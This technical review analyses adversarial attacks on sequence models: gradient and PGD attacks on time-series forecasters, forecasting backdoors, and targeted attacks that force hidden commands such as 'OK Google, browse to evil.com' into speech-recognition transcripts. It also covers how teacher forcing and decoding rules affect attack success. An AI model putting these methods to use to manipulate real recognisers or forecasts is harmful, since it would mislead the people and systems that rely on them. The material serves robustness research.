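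They then tried to change one value at output step 5 and another at output step 8. They used the Jacobian to pick one value at input step 4 and one at input step 6, and the attack made large changes only to those two. These inputs come one and two steps before their target outputs. Those distances match the lags the team had built into the data, so in this case the network had learned the dependence and the Jacobian located it.

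That is the experiment's main finding, and it rests on a single plotted example. The paper doesn't report a success rate, how far the two values moved, or how much the other 28 changed. It also doesn't compare the method with following the gradient of the distance to the target. The data suit the selection rule unusually well, because the largest entry is easy to pick when one or two inputs dominate a column, but real forecasts and translations may depend on many inputs at once. Papernot and colleagues called the two experiments a preliminary validation of their white-box attack.

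### How far the linear map can be trusted

The Jacobian describes the effect of very small changes. It holds for changes of any size in the three-step example because that network is linear, but real networks are not. The 2015 paper describes a tiny network trained to output 1 only when both inputs were 1. With the first input at 1, raising the second from 0.37 to 0.43 moved the output from 0.11 to 0.95. When the second input is near 0, its derivative is also close to zero, so an attacker relying on the Jacobian would overlook it, even though raising it to 1 changes the answer. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) makes the same objection to explaining language models by their gradients, which can miss or underestimate a token's influence. It adds second derivatives, which measure how the slope changes.

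As in the stronger attacks on classifiers, the usual remedy is to recalculate after each step. Suppose the output is tanh(x), x starts at 0 and the attacker wants an output of 0.9. The slope at 0 is 1, so the linear prediction is that x = 0.9 will give 0.9, but the actual output is 0.72. Recalculating the slope there and stepping again gives 0.86, and a third step gives 0.89. If the attacker wanted 1.2, the first linear prediction would look just as good, but no value of x would produce that output because tanh(x) is always below 1.

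In transformer language models, the slopes also change as the input moves. When Maiorca and colleagues shifted one token's embedding slightly in a random direction, the relevant part of the Jacobian changed by a broadly similar proportion, so a tiny shift leaves the Jacobian nearly unchanged. Replacing a word can move the embedding much further, and the Jacobian computed before the replacement may then be a poor guide to its effect.

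In *Audio Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner tested the fast gradient sign direction on speech recognition. They started from a recording for which they already had a working adversarial version and tracked the CTC loss for the target transcript along two straight paths of equal length. One path led to the known adversarial recording, and the other followed the fast gradient sign direction, calculated once at the original recording. The loss fell faster at first along the gradient direction but then levelled off, while along the other path it kept falling to below 10, where the transcript matched the target.

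Carlini and Wagner attribute the failure to the non-linearity of both the conversion of sound into frequency features and the many recurrent steps that follow. Their successful attack also used gradients but recalculated them at each of up to 5,000 iterations. A single gradient step could still make DeepSpeech transcribe a recording wrongly, though iterative methods did so with less distortion.

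## Attacks on forecasting models, where each output step is a number

A forecasting model outputs a number for each future time step, so an attacker can measure how far the forecast has moved toward the target at each step. Suppose a model predicts electricity demand of 40 megawatts for hour 5 and the attacker wants it to predict 50. An attack that moves the prediction to 46 has covered 60% of the distance.

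Chronos and TabPFN-TS, two of the six forecasting models that Zhang and colleagues attacked, sort values into bins and predict a probability for each bin, much as a language model predicts one for each token. Gradient attacks are impractical on these two models, so the team used only black-box attacks on them.

For the other models, the attacker can work directly on the distance to a chosen future curve y*:

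minimise Σⱼ (f(x + z)ⱼ − y*ⱼ)² while keeping |zᵢ| ≤ ε at every input step i

Some attacks use the absolute difference instead of the squared difference. The choice affects which steps move first, because squaring favours the steps furthest from the target. Cutting the distance at one step from 1.0 to 0.9 lowers the squared error by 0.19, while cutting it from 0.2 to 0.1 lowers it by 0.03. Either cut lowers the absolute error by 0.1. An attacker who cares about only a few steps can sum the error over those alone, or give the others smaller weights.

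The standard method, projected gradient descent (PGD), takes many small gradient steps and, after each one, clips any total change larger than ε back to ε.

### Whole curves and short segments

Time-series foundation models are large forecasters trained on data from many fields, and users can apply them to a new series without further training. Zhang and colleagues tested TimesFM, TimeMoE, UniTS, Moirai, Chronos and TabPFN-TS on eight datasets, including road traffic, electricity use, retail sales, weather and US births. The models received 128 past values and, for most datasets, predicted the next 48.

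The targets were altered versions of the model's own forecast:

y*ⱼ = a × f(x)ⱼ + cⱼ

Setting a to 2 doubles the forecast, and setting it to −1 flips its sign. A steadily growing c adds a drift, and a c that is nonzero only at selected steps shifts only those steps. An attacker can build such targets without knowing the true future values.

The attacks changed 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the input steps, by default the most recent ones. Zhang and colleagues chose this default after computing the gradient of the attack objective and finding that the steps nearest the forecast ranked most often among the 25 most sensitive. Moirai was also sensitive at certain fixed positions, possibly because it processes its input in blocks. Unlike the Jacobian, this gradient does not show whether hour 1 and hour 48 of a forecast depend on the same inputs.

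The limit on the size of each change is harder to interpret because it depends on the unit of measurement. The paper sets the limit at ε times the variance of the input, which is in squared units, with ε between 0.25 and 1 in the main tests. For a series with a standard deviation of 2 kilowatts, ε = 0.25 allows changes of up to 1 kilowatt, or half a standard deviation. If the same series is measured in watts, its variance is 4 million, so the limit is 1 million watts, or 500 standard deviations. The formula makes sense if every series is first rescaled to a variance of one, but even then ε = 1 allows changes of a full standard deviation, which is large.

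The table gives the average share of the starting distance that PGD covered. A negative score means the forecast ended further from the target than it began.

| Model | Forecast doubled | Steady drift | Second half offset | Last quarter offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.47 | 0.29 |
| Moirai | 0.32 | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| TimeMoE | −0.02 | 0.12 | −1.54 | −3.76 |
| UniTS | −0.01 | 0.09 | −2.61 | −6.16 |

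Targets that change the whole curve were clearly easier to hit than targets that change one segment. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models smooth over neighbouring steps, which makes it hard to move a segment without disturbing the rest of the curve.

That may be true, but the large negative scores also point to a problem with the attack. A score of −6.16 means the attacked forecast was about seven times as far from the target as the original forecast, and the attacker could have scored 0 by leaving the input unchanged. The black-box attack, SimBA, tries a change and keeps it only if the objective improves, yet 22 of its 24 average scores on segment targets were negative.

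The scores use absolute error, which could explain some of this if the attack minimised squared error. Suppose the target raised 12 of 48 steps by 1.0. Raising the whole forecast by 0.25 would reduce the mean squared error from 0.25 to about 0.19 but increase the mean absolute error from 0.25 to 0.375, for a score of −0.5. For a target like this, the mismatch cannot lower the score below −1, so it does not account for UniTS's score of about −5 under SimBA on quarter-length segments. These results are weak evidence that the models resist local changes, because a better search might have achieved much more.

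### A loss that compares frequencies

Feng and colleagues added a second measure of distance in Fre-CW. They started from an attack that Carlini and Wagner had designed for image classifiers and replaced its misclassification term with the mean squared error between forecast and target. They then added a loss based on the Fourier transform, which rewrites a series as a sum of waves of different frequencies. With F for the transform, the two parts are

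time loss = ‖z‖ + mean squared error(f(x + z), y*)

frequency loss = |F(x + z) − F(x)| + |F(f(x + z)) − F(y*)|

The first frequency term discourages changes that would give the input unusual periodic patterns, and the second pulls the forecast's periodic patterns toward the target's. A weight α between 0 and 1 balances the two losses. One equation in the paper compares the attacked forecast with the original forecast instead of the target, which would keep the forecast close to the original, but the printed algorithm uses the target.

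The tests used six datasets and two forecasters, the transformer PatchTST and the linear model DLinear, with forecasts of 96 steps and an input limit of 0.25. Averaging the six published errors for each model gives these mean absolute distances from the target:

| Attack | PatchTST | DLinear |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.313 | 0.308 |
| Fast gradient sign | 0.255 | 0.257 |
| PGD | 0.241 | 0.230 |
| Adapted Carlini and Wagner | 0.211 | 0.212 |
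| Fre-CW | 0.200 | 0.202 |

The frequency loss reduces the remaining distance by only about 5%. It also suits whole curves better than single steps, because each frequency depends on every step and a spike at one step spreads evenly across all frequencies.

The drop from 0.31 to 0.20 overstates the attack's success because of how the target was chosen. The target was the series y raised by a tenth of its magnitude, and y appears to be the true future, not the model's forecast. On the ETTh1 dataset, PatchTST's unattacked forecast was 0.420 from the target. In *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting* (Su, Bao and Zhang, 2026), four other models had ordinary errors of 0.400 to 0.452 on the same dataset, also over 96 steps. Most of the starting distance was therefore probably ordinary forecasting error, so moving the forecast toward the target partly means making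 it more accurate. A real attacker also would not know the true future when choosing a target.

### One reading in many windows

A forecasting model in regular use makes a new forecast each time a reading arrives. If its input is the last 96 hourly readings, each reading appears in 96 successive input windows. Most attacks optimise the perturbation for each window separately, and Su and colleagues point out that these attacks therefore change the same reading differently in different windows.

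Two windows are enough to show the conflict. Let a model read two hours and predict the next as

forecast = 1.5 × latest reading − 0.5 × previous reading

The attacker wants to raise every forecast and may change each reading by up to 0.1. The best changes for each window are:

| | Hour 1 | Hour 2 | Hour 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Window A, which predicts hour 3 | −0.1 | +0.1 | |
| Window B, which predicts hour 4 | | −0.1 | +0.1 |

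Each attack alone raises its forecast by 0.20, but the record can hold only one value for hour 2. If the attacker raises that value, forecast A rises by 0.20 and forecast B rises by 0.10. If the attacker lowers it, B rises by 0.20 and A falls by 0.10.

Su and colleagues require the change at each timestamp to be the same in every window that contains it. Their method adds the gradients from all those windows and changes the value in the direction given by the sign of the sum. In the example, the gradients at hour 2 are 1.5 and −0.5, which sum to 1, so the attacker raises the reading.

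The rule matters most for an attacker who tampers with a sensor or a stored record. An attacker who intercepts each window on its way to the model could send conflicting versions of the same reading, although repeated changes to it are easy to detect.

Obeying the constraint can make an attack much weaker. The team tested this on road traffic data with the forecaster TimesNet, using an untargeted white-box attack that could change each reading by up to 10%. Most unconstrained attacks raised the mean squared error by 86% to 105%, and PGD raised it by 60%. The unified attack raised it by 15.5%. When the team made the fast gradient sign method obey the constraint by picking one of the conflicting changes at random, the error rose by only 3.8%. Studies that attack each window separately may therefore greatly overstate what someone tampering with a sensor could do, though this comparison covers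 only one model and one dataset.

Perturbations built on TimesNet increased the error of each of three other forecasters by less than 1% on average, with or without the constraint.

The method also needs information that a live attacker lacks. The gradients for a reading come partly from windows that end as much as 95 hours after it, and the loss uses the true future values.

### Choosing when to attack

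*INTARG* (Kirman Tokgoz, Gungor and colleagues, 2026) considered an attacker who sees only recent data and acts on fewer than 10% of time steps. The target was a small neural network that predicted household electricity use one step ahead. The system also computed a prediction interval for each forecast, a range meant to contain the true value with a set probability. The attack ran only when this interval was wider than about 90% of recent ones.

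The paper treats a wide interval as a sign of confidence, but a wide interval normally indicates uncertainty, and the paper itself explains that intervals widen in volatile periods. The attack therefore seems to target the moments when the forecasts are least certain, many of which are peaks in demand.

On the steps it targeted, a selective attack produced a root mean squared error up to 2.17 times that of a non-selective attack on one dataset and up to 2.42 times on another. These ratios do not account for the model's error on clean inputs, which may already have been high at those steps. If so, part of the advantage comes from choosing hard steps and not from the perturbation. The advantage also shrinks as the allowed perturbation grows. For one iterative attack on the first dataset, the selective version's error was 117% higher than the non-selective version's at a limit of 0.05, but 8%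 higher at 0.15.

### Moving one series through others

Earlier work showed that an attacker can change a series' forecast without altering that series' history. In *Robust Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting*, Liu, Park and colleagues (2022) attacked DeepVAR, which forecasts several related series together. They chose a target for certain forecast steps of one series and altered only a limited number of the other series. To select these, they first ran PGD with all the series free to change, then excluded the target series and kept the perturbations only for those with the largest total change.

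An attack on forecasts of ten customers' electricity use targeted the last of 24 hourly forecasts for one customer. Altering one other customer's history raised the forecast loss by 20%, altering five raised it by 102%, and altering all nine raised it by 190%. The changes could be as large as half the highest past value. On road traffic data, the attack targeted the last two steps of two series. Altering one or three other series slightly reduced the loss, while altering nine roughly doubled it.

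### What an average error hides

A mean absolute error of 0.1 over ten steps can come from one step off by 1.0 or from ten steps each off by 0.1. None of these studies reports a full set of errors by forecast step. Zhang et al., Feng et al. and Su et al. average over the whole forecast, so their tables cannot show whether an attack changed the earlier or later hours. INTARG forecasts only one step. Liu, Park et al. score only the steps and series they target, so they measure the effect there but not changes to other steps and series.

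*Beyond Immediate Activation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied backdoors, in which the attacker alters training data so that a trigger in a later input produces a chosen pattern in the forecast. The pattern could start at a different step for each variable. The paper reported the error at the targeted positions separately from the error elsewhere, which is the most informative split.

On weather data, one version of the new attack had an average error of 3.48 at the targeted positions and 14.46 elsewhere. For BackTime, an earlier backdoor attack, the figures were 23.22 and 11.39. The pattern covered 7 of 12 forecast steps in 30% of the variables, or about 17.5% of all the forecast values. Averaged over all the values, the error would be roughly 12.5 for the new attack and 13.5 for BackTime, even though their errors at the targeted positions differ nearly sevenfold.

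This split still groups the seven steps of the pattern together. The error outside the pattern is also measured against the actual weather, so it combines unintended changes from the attack with the model's ordinary mistakes. Comparing the attacked and unattacked forecasts at those positions would separate the two.

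## Why earlier output words affect later ones under attack

In an autoregressive model, a perturbation can affect output step j in two ways. It can change the scores at step j directly, or it can change an earlier output word that the model uses as input when computing step j. Only the direct effect is possible in a forecaster that predicts all its steps at once, or in a CTC recogniser, which labels each frame without using earlier labels as input.

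Gradients don't capture the second route. As a perturbation grows, the top-scoring token stays the same until another token overtakes it, and then the choice switches abruptly. The derivative of that choice is zero on both sides of the switch and undefined at it. An attacker who computes the gradient of a score at step j therefore learns how the score responds while the earlier words stay the same, but not what would happen if one of them changed.

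Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, measured how much error jumps of this kind can cause in a gradient calculation. The jumps came from a language model's choices of which internal sub-networks, called experts, should process each token, not from word choices. Nguyen added up gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one, which should give the total change in a word's score. When the model could switch experts along the way, the sum was off by a median of 47%, even with 200 points on the path. With the experts fixed, the error fell to 17%.

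### A two-step example

Suppose a model writes two words, A or B and then C or D, with these logits:

| | Scores |
|---|---|
| Step 1 | A 1.0, B 0.8 |
| Step 2, after A | C 2, D 0 |
| Step 2, after B | C 0, D 2 |

Greedy decoding gives "A C". For each output, the next table shows how far the attacker must shift the difference between the two logits at each step to get that output, and the cross-entropy loss under teacher forcing before any attack.

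| Output | Words changed | Shift at step 1 | Shift at step 2 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A C | 0 | none | none | 0.73 |
| B D | 2 | 0.2 | none | 0.93 |
| A D | 1 | none | 2 | 2.73 |
| B C | 1 | 0.2 | 2 | 2.93 |

The attacker can get "B D" by pushing B slightly past A, because D then wins at step 2 without any further change. Getting "A D" changes one word instead of two, but the attacker has to overcome a gap of 2, ten times the gap between A and B. "B C" also changes only one word, but it needs both shifts.

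Real sentences have the same structure. If a translation begins "She was", changing the first word to "They" makes "were" likely at the next step. "They were" may well take a smaller perturbation than "They was", even though it changes more words. Targets whose continuations are already probable under the model need only small perturbations, while an isolated change in the middle of an otherwise preserved sentence has to counteract the influence of the words around it.

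Suppose the attacker only wants D in second place and does not care about the first word. The gradient of D's score, computed with the model's own first word A, points toward closing the gap of 2. An attacker following it would miss that a shift of 0.2 at step 1 is enough to put D second. Testing small shifts does not help either, because a shift of 0.19 at step 1 leaves the output at "A C".

Averaging over the possible first words takes the second route into account again. The total probability of D at step 2 is 0.45 × 0.88 + 0.55 × 0.12 = 0.46, and it rises smoothly to 0.50 as B's probability rises to equal A's. The sum has two terms here, but with a vocabulary of 10,000 words, step 10 has 10³⁶ possible histories, so an attacker would have to sample them.

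Teacher forcing avoids the problem in a different way. The attacker specifies a whole target sequence, and the loss for "B D" scores D after B, where D is already the most likely word. The losses in the table therefore rank the three targets correctly. But the attacker has to think of "B D" first, because they cannot tell from the loss for "A D" that an easier sequence also ends in D.

Under greedy decoding, the second route lets a changed output word affect only the words after it. When Ebrahimi and colleagues misspelled "psychotherapist", an earlier phrase in the translation also changed from "wizard maker" to "brick maker". The misspelling must have affected that phrase directly, through the encoder.

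### When teacher forcing predicts the real output

Let the target be t₁, …, tₘ, where tₘ is the end-of-sequence token. Greedy decoding outputs exactly this target if every tⱼ has the highest logit given the perturbed input and the earlier target tokens t₁, …, tⱼ₋₁. A low teacher-forced loss does not guarantee that the model outputs the target.

The proof is by induction on the output step. At step 1 there are no earlier tokens, so teacher forcing and real decoding compute the same logits, and the model outputs t₁. If the model has output t₁, …, tⱼ₋₁, its history matches the one used in teacher forcing, so the logits at step j also match, and the model outputs tⱼ. This continues up to tₘ, where the output stops.

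Conversely, if greedy decoding outputs the target, each target token must have ranked first, or tied for first, given the ones before it. A transformer can compute all the teacher-forced steps in one parallel pass, so an attacker can check for complete success without generating any text.

If step k is the first step where the target token fails to rank first, the guarantee covers only the tokens before step k. The real output has a different token at step k, so every later teacher-forced score is computed from a prefix that the model didn't output.

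Teacher-forced accuracy can overestimate or underestimate how much of the target appears in the real output. Before any attack, the target "B D" has a teacher-forced accuracy of 50%, because B does not rank first at step 1 but D ranks first after B. The real output, "A C", matches neither token. For the target "B C", teacher-forced accuracy is zero because C does not rank first after B either, yet the real output has C in the right place. The position of the first miss is more informative than the accuracy. If 19 of 20 target tokens rank first, the first 19 tokens of the real output are correct when the miss is at step 20, but none is guaranteed to be correct when the miss is at step 1.

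### Beam search and other decoding rules

Beam search compares whole sequences, so it may not return the target even if each target word ranks first at its step. If C in the example scores 4 after A instead of 2, and the attacker has pushed B's score just past A's, greedy decoding gives "B D", whose probability is about 0.50 × 0.88 = 0.44. But "A C" has a probability of about 0.50 × 0.98 = 0.49, so a beam of two returns it instead. To prevent this, the attacker has to raise B's score above A's by 0.11, for a total shift of about 0.31 instead of 0.2. Beam search can also help the attacker by returning a target whose first word did not rank first.

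A stricter condition applies to both decoders. If the total teacher-forced loss is below log 2 (about 0.69), the target's probability is above one half. Every prefix of the target is at least that probable, so it outranks all other prefixes of the same length and stays in the beam. The complete target then outranks every other sequence, provided that the search runs until the target is complete and ranks sequences by total probability. A 20-token target needs an average probability of about 0.97 per token to meet this condition. Dividing log-probabilities by length removes the guarantee, because a longer sequence with a lower total log-probability can have a better average.

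Deployed systems often add more rules. *From Text Metrics to Model Internals* (2026) describes how Whisper starts with a beam of five and switches to random sampling, at increasing temperature, when its output looks unreliable. The reliability check uses the average log-probability, the repetitiveness of the text and the estimated chance that the audio contains no speech. An adversarial recording that yields the target under greedy decoding may therefore fail under these settings, or succeed on one run and fail on the next. Some decoders also forbid repeating any three-token phrase. If each word is one token, such a decoder cannot output "no no no no", whatever the logits.

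### How much each word depends on the input

The importance of the second route depends on how heavily a model relies on its own earlier output. Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2020) measured this for English–French transformers in *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation*. They passed the predicted word's score back through the network layer by layer, dividing it among each layer's inputs so that the total stayed constant. This gives each source word and earlier output word a share of the prediction, and the shares add up to 1.

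The first output word depends entirely on the source, because there is no earlier output. After that, the source has less relative influence as the translation gets longer, and its influence drops sharply at the end-of-sequence token. When the model stops therefore depends largely on the words it has already produced, so an attacker can indirectly change the output's length by changing earlier words.

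Voita and colleagues also replaced the start of the translation with the start of an unrelated sentence. Even one unrelated token greatly reduced the source's share at all later positions. Teacher forcing in an attack is much like this experiment, because it feeds the model fluent target text unrelated to the input. Their result suggests that the model will then rely on the target text, which helps the attacker wherever the target continues naturally.

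The size of the effect depends on training. Models relied more on the source if they were trained on more data, or with a method that scores their own complete translations instead of using teacher forcing. Teacher forcing never exposes a model to its own mistakes during training, a mismatch known as exposure bias. The comparison suggests that this mismatch makes models rely too heavily on earlier output.

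More recently, Nguyen used summed gradients to estimate how much each part of the text contributed to the predictions of OLMoE, an open language model, as it answered 120 short questions in at most 16 tokens each. The model's own earlier words received 29% of the total score, the question 25% and the system prompt 10%. The remaining 36% went to formatting tokens, much of it to the token that marks the start of the text, which tends to score highly despite carrying no content.

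The question also shaped the generated words, so these shares do not mean that it mattered less than they did. Nguyen calls this misreading the self-attribution fallacy, and illustrates it with a translation of "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". The words "Le chien est" help to predict "noir", but "black" accounts for its meaning. When Nguyen held the generated words fixed and divided the score among the prompt tokens alone, about half of the five highest-ranked prompt tokens changed. The two calculations could therefore give an attacker different lists of input words to alter.

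*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) counts both routes by recording how much each generated token draws on every token before it, then passing these influences back through the generated text. Counting both can make a difference. For example, suppose the first output word draws 90% on input word P and 10% on input word Q, and the second draws 10% on P, 30% on Q and 60% on the first output word.

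| Influence on the second output word | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Through the first output word | 0.60 × 0.90 = 0.54 | 0.60 × 0.10 = 0.06 |
| Total | 0.64 | 0.36 |

Judged by direct influence, Q looks three times as important as P. With both routes counted, P comes out well ahead.

Many methods still count only direct effects. In *Shared Semantics, Divergent Mechanisms*, for example, Cho, Roh and Kim (2026) average the direct effects of prompt features over a whole continuation. They acknowledge that this omits effects that pass through intermediate steps.

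Even a complete graph can only suggest where to attack. It treats influence as proportional, but an attack has no effect through an earlier output word until that word changes. A source word's share of a prediction's score also doesn't measure how sensitive the prediction is to that word, since the word can account for a large part of a prediction that no small perturbation would change.

### Why the first token gets extra weight

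Olivier and Raj (2022), in *There is more than one kind of robustness*, adapted the attack from *Audio Adversarial Examples* to Whisper, which is autoregressive, and found that it had trouble. The first predicted token was particularly hard to push toward the target. They therefore gave it more weight in the loss:

loss = [(1 + λ) × ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₘ] / (m + λ)

Here ℓⱼ is the cross-entropy loss at step j and m is the number of target tokens. They set λ to 1, which gives the first token twice the weight of each other token. In a ten-token target, this raises the first token's share of the total weight from 10% to 18%.

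Olivier and Raj do not explain why the first token is so hard to change, but the evidence from translation suggests a reason. In their target sentence, "OK Google, browse to evil.com", "Google" becomes more likely once the model has output "OK", and a command becomes more likely after "OK Google". The first token has no earlier target words before it, so the perturbation alone has to make it likely. In the two-step example, B contributes 0.80 to the loss for "B D", and D only 0.13.

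A miss at the first token is also the most damaging, because no part of the output is then guaranteed to match the target. An unweighted loss gives equal losses at steps 1 and 10 the same weight, even though only a miss at step 1 puts the whole transcript at risk.

It is unclear how much the weighting helps, because Olivier and Raj report no targeted results without it. With it, their attacks produced the exact target transcript for 53% to 100% of recordings, depending on the Whisper model. In *GhostPrefix*, Liu, Innuganti and Yan (2026) still put a larger weight on Whisper's first token.

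### Runaway and local errors in speech recognition

If earlier errors feed later ones, an attack on an autoregressive recogniser should produce different mistakes from an attack on a CTC recogniser. *TransferBreaker* (Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues, 2026) compared the two under untargeted attacks, which perturbed each recording to raise the loss of its correct transcript. It found that the autoregressive model, Whisper, mostly made insertion errors, with its decoder falling into repetition loops or producing fluent text unrelated to the audio. The CTC models, Wav2Vec2 and MMS, mostly made substitutions and deletions near the corrupted sound.

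They explain that the number of audio frames limits the length of a CTC transcript, while an autoregressive decoder takes its own mistakes as input and can keep generating output until it reaches a length limit.

Error rates alone do not distinguish the two types. These results are for Portuguese, with each attack applied to the model it was built on. Character error rate is word error rate computed on characters instead of words.

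| Model | Type | Word error rate, clean | Word error rate, attacked | Character error rate, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper Medium | autoregressive | 22.2% | 147.9% | 86.7% |
| Whisper Large V3 Turbo | autoregressive | 16.9% | 158.6% | 89.1% |
| Wav2Vec2 | CTC | 30.0% | 117.2% | 62.6% |
| MMS | CTC | 19.8% | 171.0% | 84.9% |

MMS, a CTC model, has the highest word error rate. Substitutions and deletions together cannot exceed 100% of the reference words, so MMS must have inserted at least 71 words for every 100 in the reference, and Whisper Medium at least 48. Nafez and colleagues attribute the CTC insertions to fragmentation, in which one word breaks into several malformed pieces. In their Polish example, "zbiory byty obfite" becomes "z biory ble o bfte". This output has five word errors against three reference words, a word error rate of 167%, but only about a third of the characters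 are wrong.

The character error rates also suggest that long loops were uncommon in these tests. A transcript's extra length, as a fraction of the reference length, cannot exceed its character error rate, so Whisper Medium's attacked transcripts were on average at most 1.87 times as long as the references. In the example Nafez and colleagues give for Whisper, a ten-word sentence about a late train became a seven-word subtitle credit thanking viewers for watching, which counts as seven substitutions, three deletions and no insertions. The example illustrates their other point, that such a transcript reads naturally and gives no sign of an error.

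Better evidence for repetition loops comes from audio that was damaged without an attacker. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (2026) masked 30% of the audio in a set of recordings and sorted the inserted words by type. Whisper-small made 51,797 insertions, and 86% were repetition loops, some repeating a phrase hundreds of times. Whisper-large-v3 made 10,365, and 35% were loops. For Wav2Vec2, loops made up less than 2% of insertions.

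Not all autoregressive decoders loop, however. In the same tests, a recogniser built on the language model Qwen3 hardly repeated itself, while another, Granite, did so often. The paper links the difference to how strongly each system compresses the audio before it reaches the decoder. *Beyond Transcription* (2025) altered individual components of Whisper's decoder and traced repetition mainly to cross-attention, the part that processes the encoded audio. Intervening on a single attention head, a small unit within these layers, suppressed 78.1% of the repetition. How the decoder uses the audio therefore seems to affect whether a loop starts, though feedback from earlier words may keep it going.

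Decoding settings also affect the measured error rate. *Phoneme-identity depth profiles do not reliably predict LoRA placement for dysarthric ASR* (2026) tested Whisper-small on speech affected by motor disorders and at first measured a character error rate of 103.57%. The decoder was greedy and could produce up to 200 tokens for clips that averaged 2.4 seconds. With a beam of five, a ban on repeated three-token phrases and a length limit tied to the clip's duration, the error rate fell by 26 percentage points. Versions of the model adapted to such speech improved by less than 5 points because they had few repetition loops to suppress. A word error rate above 100% under attack may likewise be partly due to a generous length limit.

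## Forcing a whole transcript in speech recognition

Forcing a whole transcript means making every word of the output match a chosen text. Before 2018, the best attack of this kind, Houdini, worked only when the target sounded like the original speech. Its developers concluded that targeted attacks seemed much harder on speech than on images. *Audio Adversarial Examples* removed the need for a similar-sounding target, making DeepSpeech transcribe any recording as almost any text.

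### Searching for a quiet perturbation

The attacker wants the quietest perturbation z that makes the transcript C(x + z) equal to the target t:

minimise dB(z) − dB(x) such that C(x + z) = t

Here dB is a signal's peak loudness in decibels, so the difference is negative when the perturbation is quieter than the recording. At −20 dB, the perturbation's peak is a tenth of the recording's, and at −40 dB it is a hundredth.

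As Szegedy and colleagues did for image classifiers, Carlini and Wagner replaced the condition with a loss, in this case the CTC loss of the target. They also found that a search that minimises peak loudness tends to oscillate without settling, so they penalised the perturbation's total energy and made peak loudness a limit:

minimise ‖z‖² + c × CTC loss(x + z, t) such that dB(z) − dB(x) ≤ τ

The attack starts with a high limit τ. Each time it finds a perturbation that works, it lowers τ and continues from there, until it can't find another one that works.

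A CTC loss of zero would mean that the model gives the target a probability of 1, but the decoded transcript can match the target at a much higher loss. In the earlier test of the fast gradient sign direction, it matched at a loss of about 10, or a probability of about 0.00005. Such a small probability can be enough because the rest is spread over an enormous number of other transcripts. The attacker therefore has to decode the output to know whether the attack has worked.

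Carlini and Wagner counted an attack as successful only when the transcript matched the target character for character. They gave each of the first 100 test recordings in Mozilla's Common Voice collection ten incorrect targets, chosen at random from those short enough to fit the recording. The attack succeeded for every pair of recording and target. The mean distortion was −31 dB, meaning that the distortion's peak was about 3% of the recording's peak. The 95% interval ran from −15 dB to −45 dB, or 18% to 0.6%.

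Each extra character in the target raised the perturbation's peak by about 0.1 dB, so a target 50 characters longer needs a peak about 1.8 times as high. Longer original phrases were easier to attack, and the two effects seemed to roughly cancel, though Carlini and Wagner could not confirm this statistically. They suggest that longer phrases are easier because they contain more sounds, so the attack can silence those it does not need and keep a sequence that nearly fits the target.

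### Stopping once a character is right

The CTC loss keeps falling as the model becomes more certain of characters that are already right. In Carlini and Wagner's example, the target is "ABCD" and the current transcript is "ABCX". Only the X has to change, but the attack also keeps making the model more certain of A, B and C.

For example, suppose the clip has four frames, so only one alignment can produce "ABCD". The pull in the table is how fast the CTC loss falls as the target character's logit rises. Here it equals one minus that character's probability.

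| Frame | Target character | Strongest rival | Pull of the CTC loss | Margin loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 2 | B, 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 3 | C, 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 4 | D, 0.30 | X, 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.20 |

The three correct characters account for 0.45 of the total pull of 1.15, or 39%. The margin loss in the last column avoids this:

margin loss = max(score of the strongest rival − score of the target character, 0)

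It is zero once the target character has the highest score, so only D still contributes. The paper's formula swaps the two scores. Minimising it as printed would lower the scores of target characters that already lead, but the accompanying explanation makes the intended order clear.

The margin loss needs a target label for every frame, and there are too many possible alignments to try them all. Carlini and Wagner therefore ran the CTC attack first, then held the alignment it produced fixed while they refined the perturbation.

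They also gave each frame its own weight:

minimise ‖z‖² + Σᵢ cᵢ × margin lossᵢ such that dB(z) − dB(x) ≤ τ

Some characters are harder to force than others. A single weight c must be large enough for the hardest one, which makes it larger than necessary for the rest. A separate weight for each character lets the attack concentrate on the hard ones.

The refined attack reduced the mean distortion from −31 dB to −38 dB, which cut the peak by more than half. Carlini and Wagner do not separate the effects of the margin loss, the weights and the extra round of optimisation.

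The quieter attack is guaranteed to work only with greedy decoding. In the earlier two-frame example, the blank is the most probable symbol in both frames, so an empty target has a margin loss of zero and greedy decoding outputs it. Beam search can still output "a", which is the more probable text. In Carlini and Wagner's tests with beam search, the transcript was often closer to the target than to the original phrase but did not match the target. They count these cases as failures and don't report how close the transcripts came.

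How loud the perturbation has to be varies widely with the task:

| Task | Mean distortion | Perturbation peak as a share of the recording's |
|---|---|---|
| Turn speech into an empty transcript | below −45 dB | under 0.6% |
| Force a sentence on speech, refined attack | −38 dB | 1.3% |
| Force a sentence on speech, CTC attack | −31 dB | 2.8% |
| Force a sentence on classical music | −20 dB | 10% |
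| Force 50 characters per second | −18 dB | 13% |

DeepSpeech outputs one label per frame at 50 frames per second, so the last row is the maximum possible rate. At that rate, the attacker has to force a particular character in every frame and can't use blanks or repeats to vary the alignment.

These perturbations are also fragile. Random noise too weak to affect ordinary transcription removed the target text. The perturbation had to be about 10 dB louder to withstand such noise and about 15 dB louder to withstand MP3 compression.

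### From DeepSpeech to Whisper

DeepSpeech is a CTC model, whereas Lingvo is autoregressive. In *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019) attacked Lingvo using the cross-entropy loss of the target. They paired 1,000 recordings with 1,000 unrelated sentences of similar length, and every attack made Lingvo output the target sentence exactly. By comparison, Lingvo transcribed only 58.6% of the unaltered recordings without an error.

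The team also made the perturbation harder to hear by placing it at frequencies where louder sounds in the recording mask it. They played listeners one recording at a time and asked whether they heard background noise. Listeners reported noise in 19% of the clean recordings, 23% of those altered by the new attack and 66% of those altered by Carlini and Wagner's 2018 attack, even though its perturbations were quiet.

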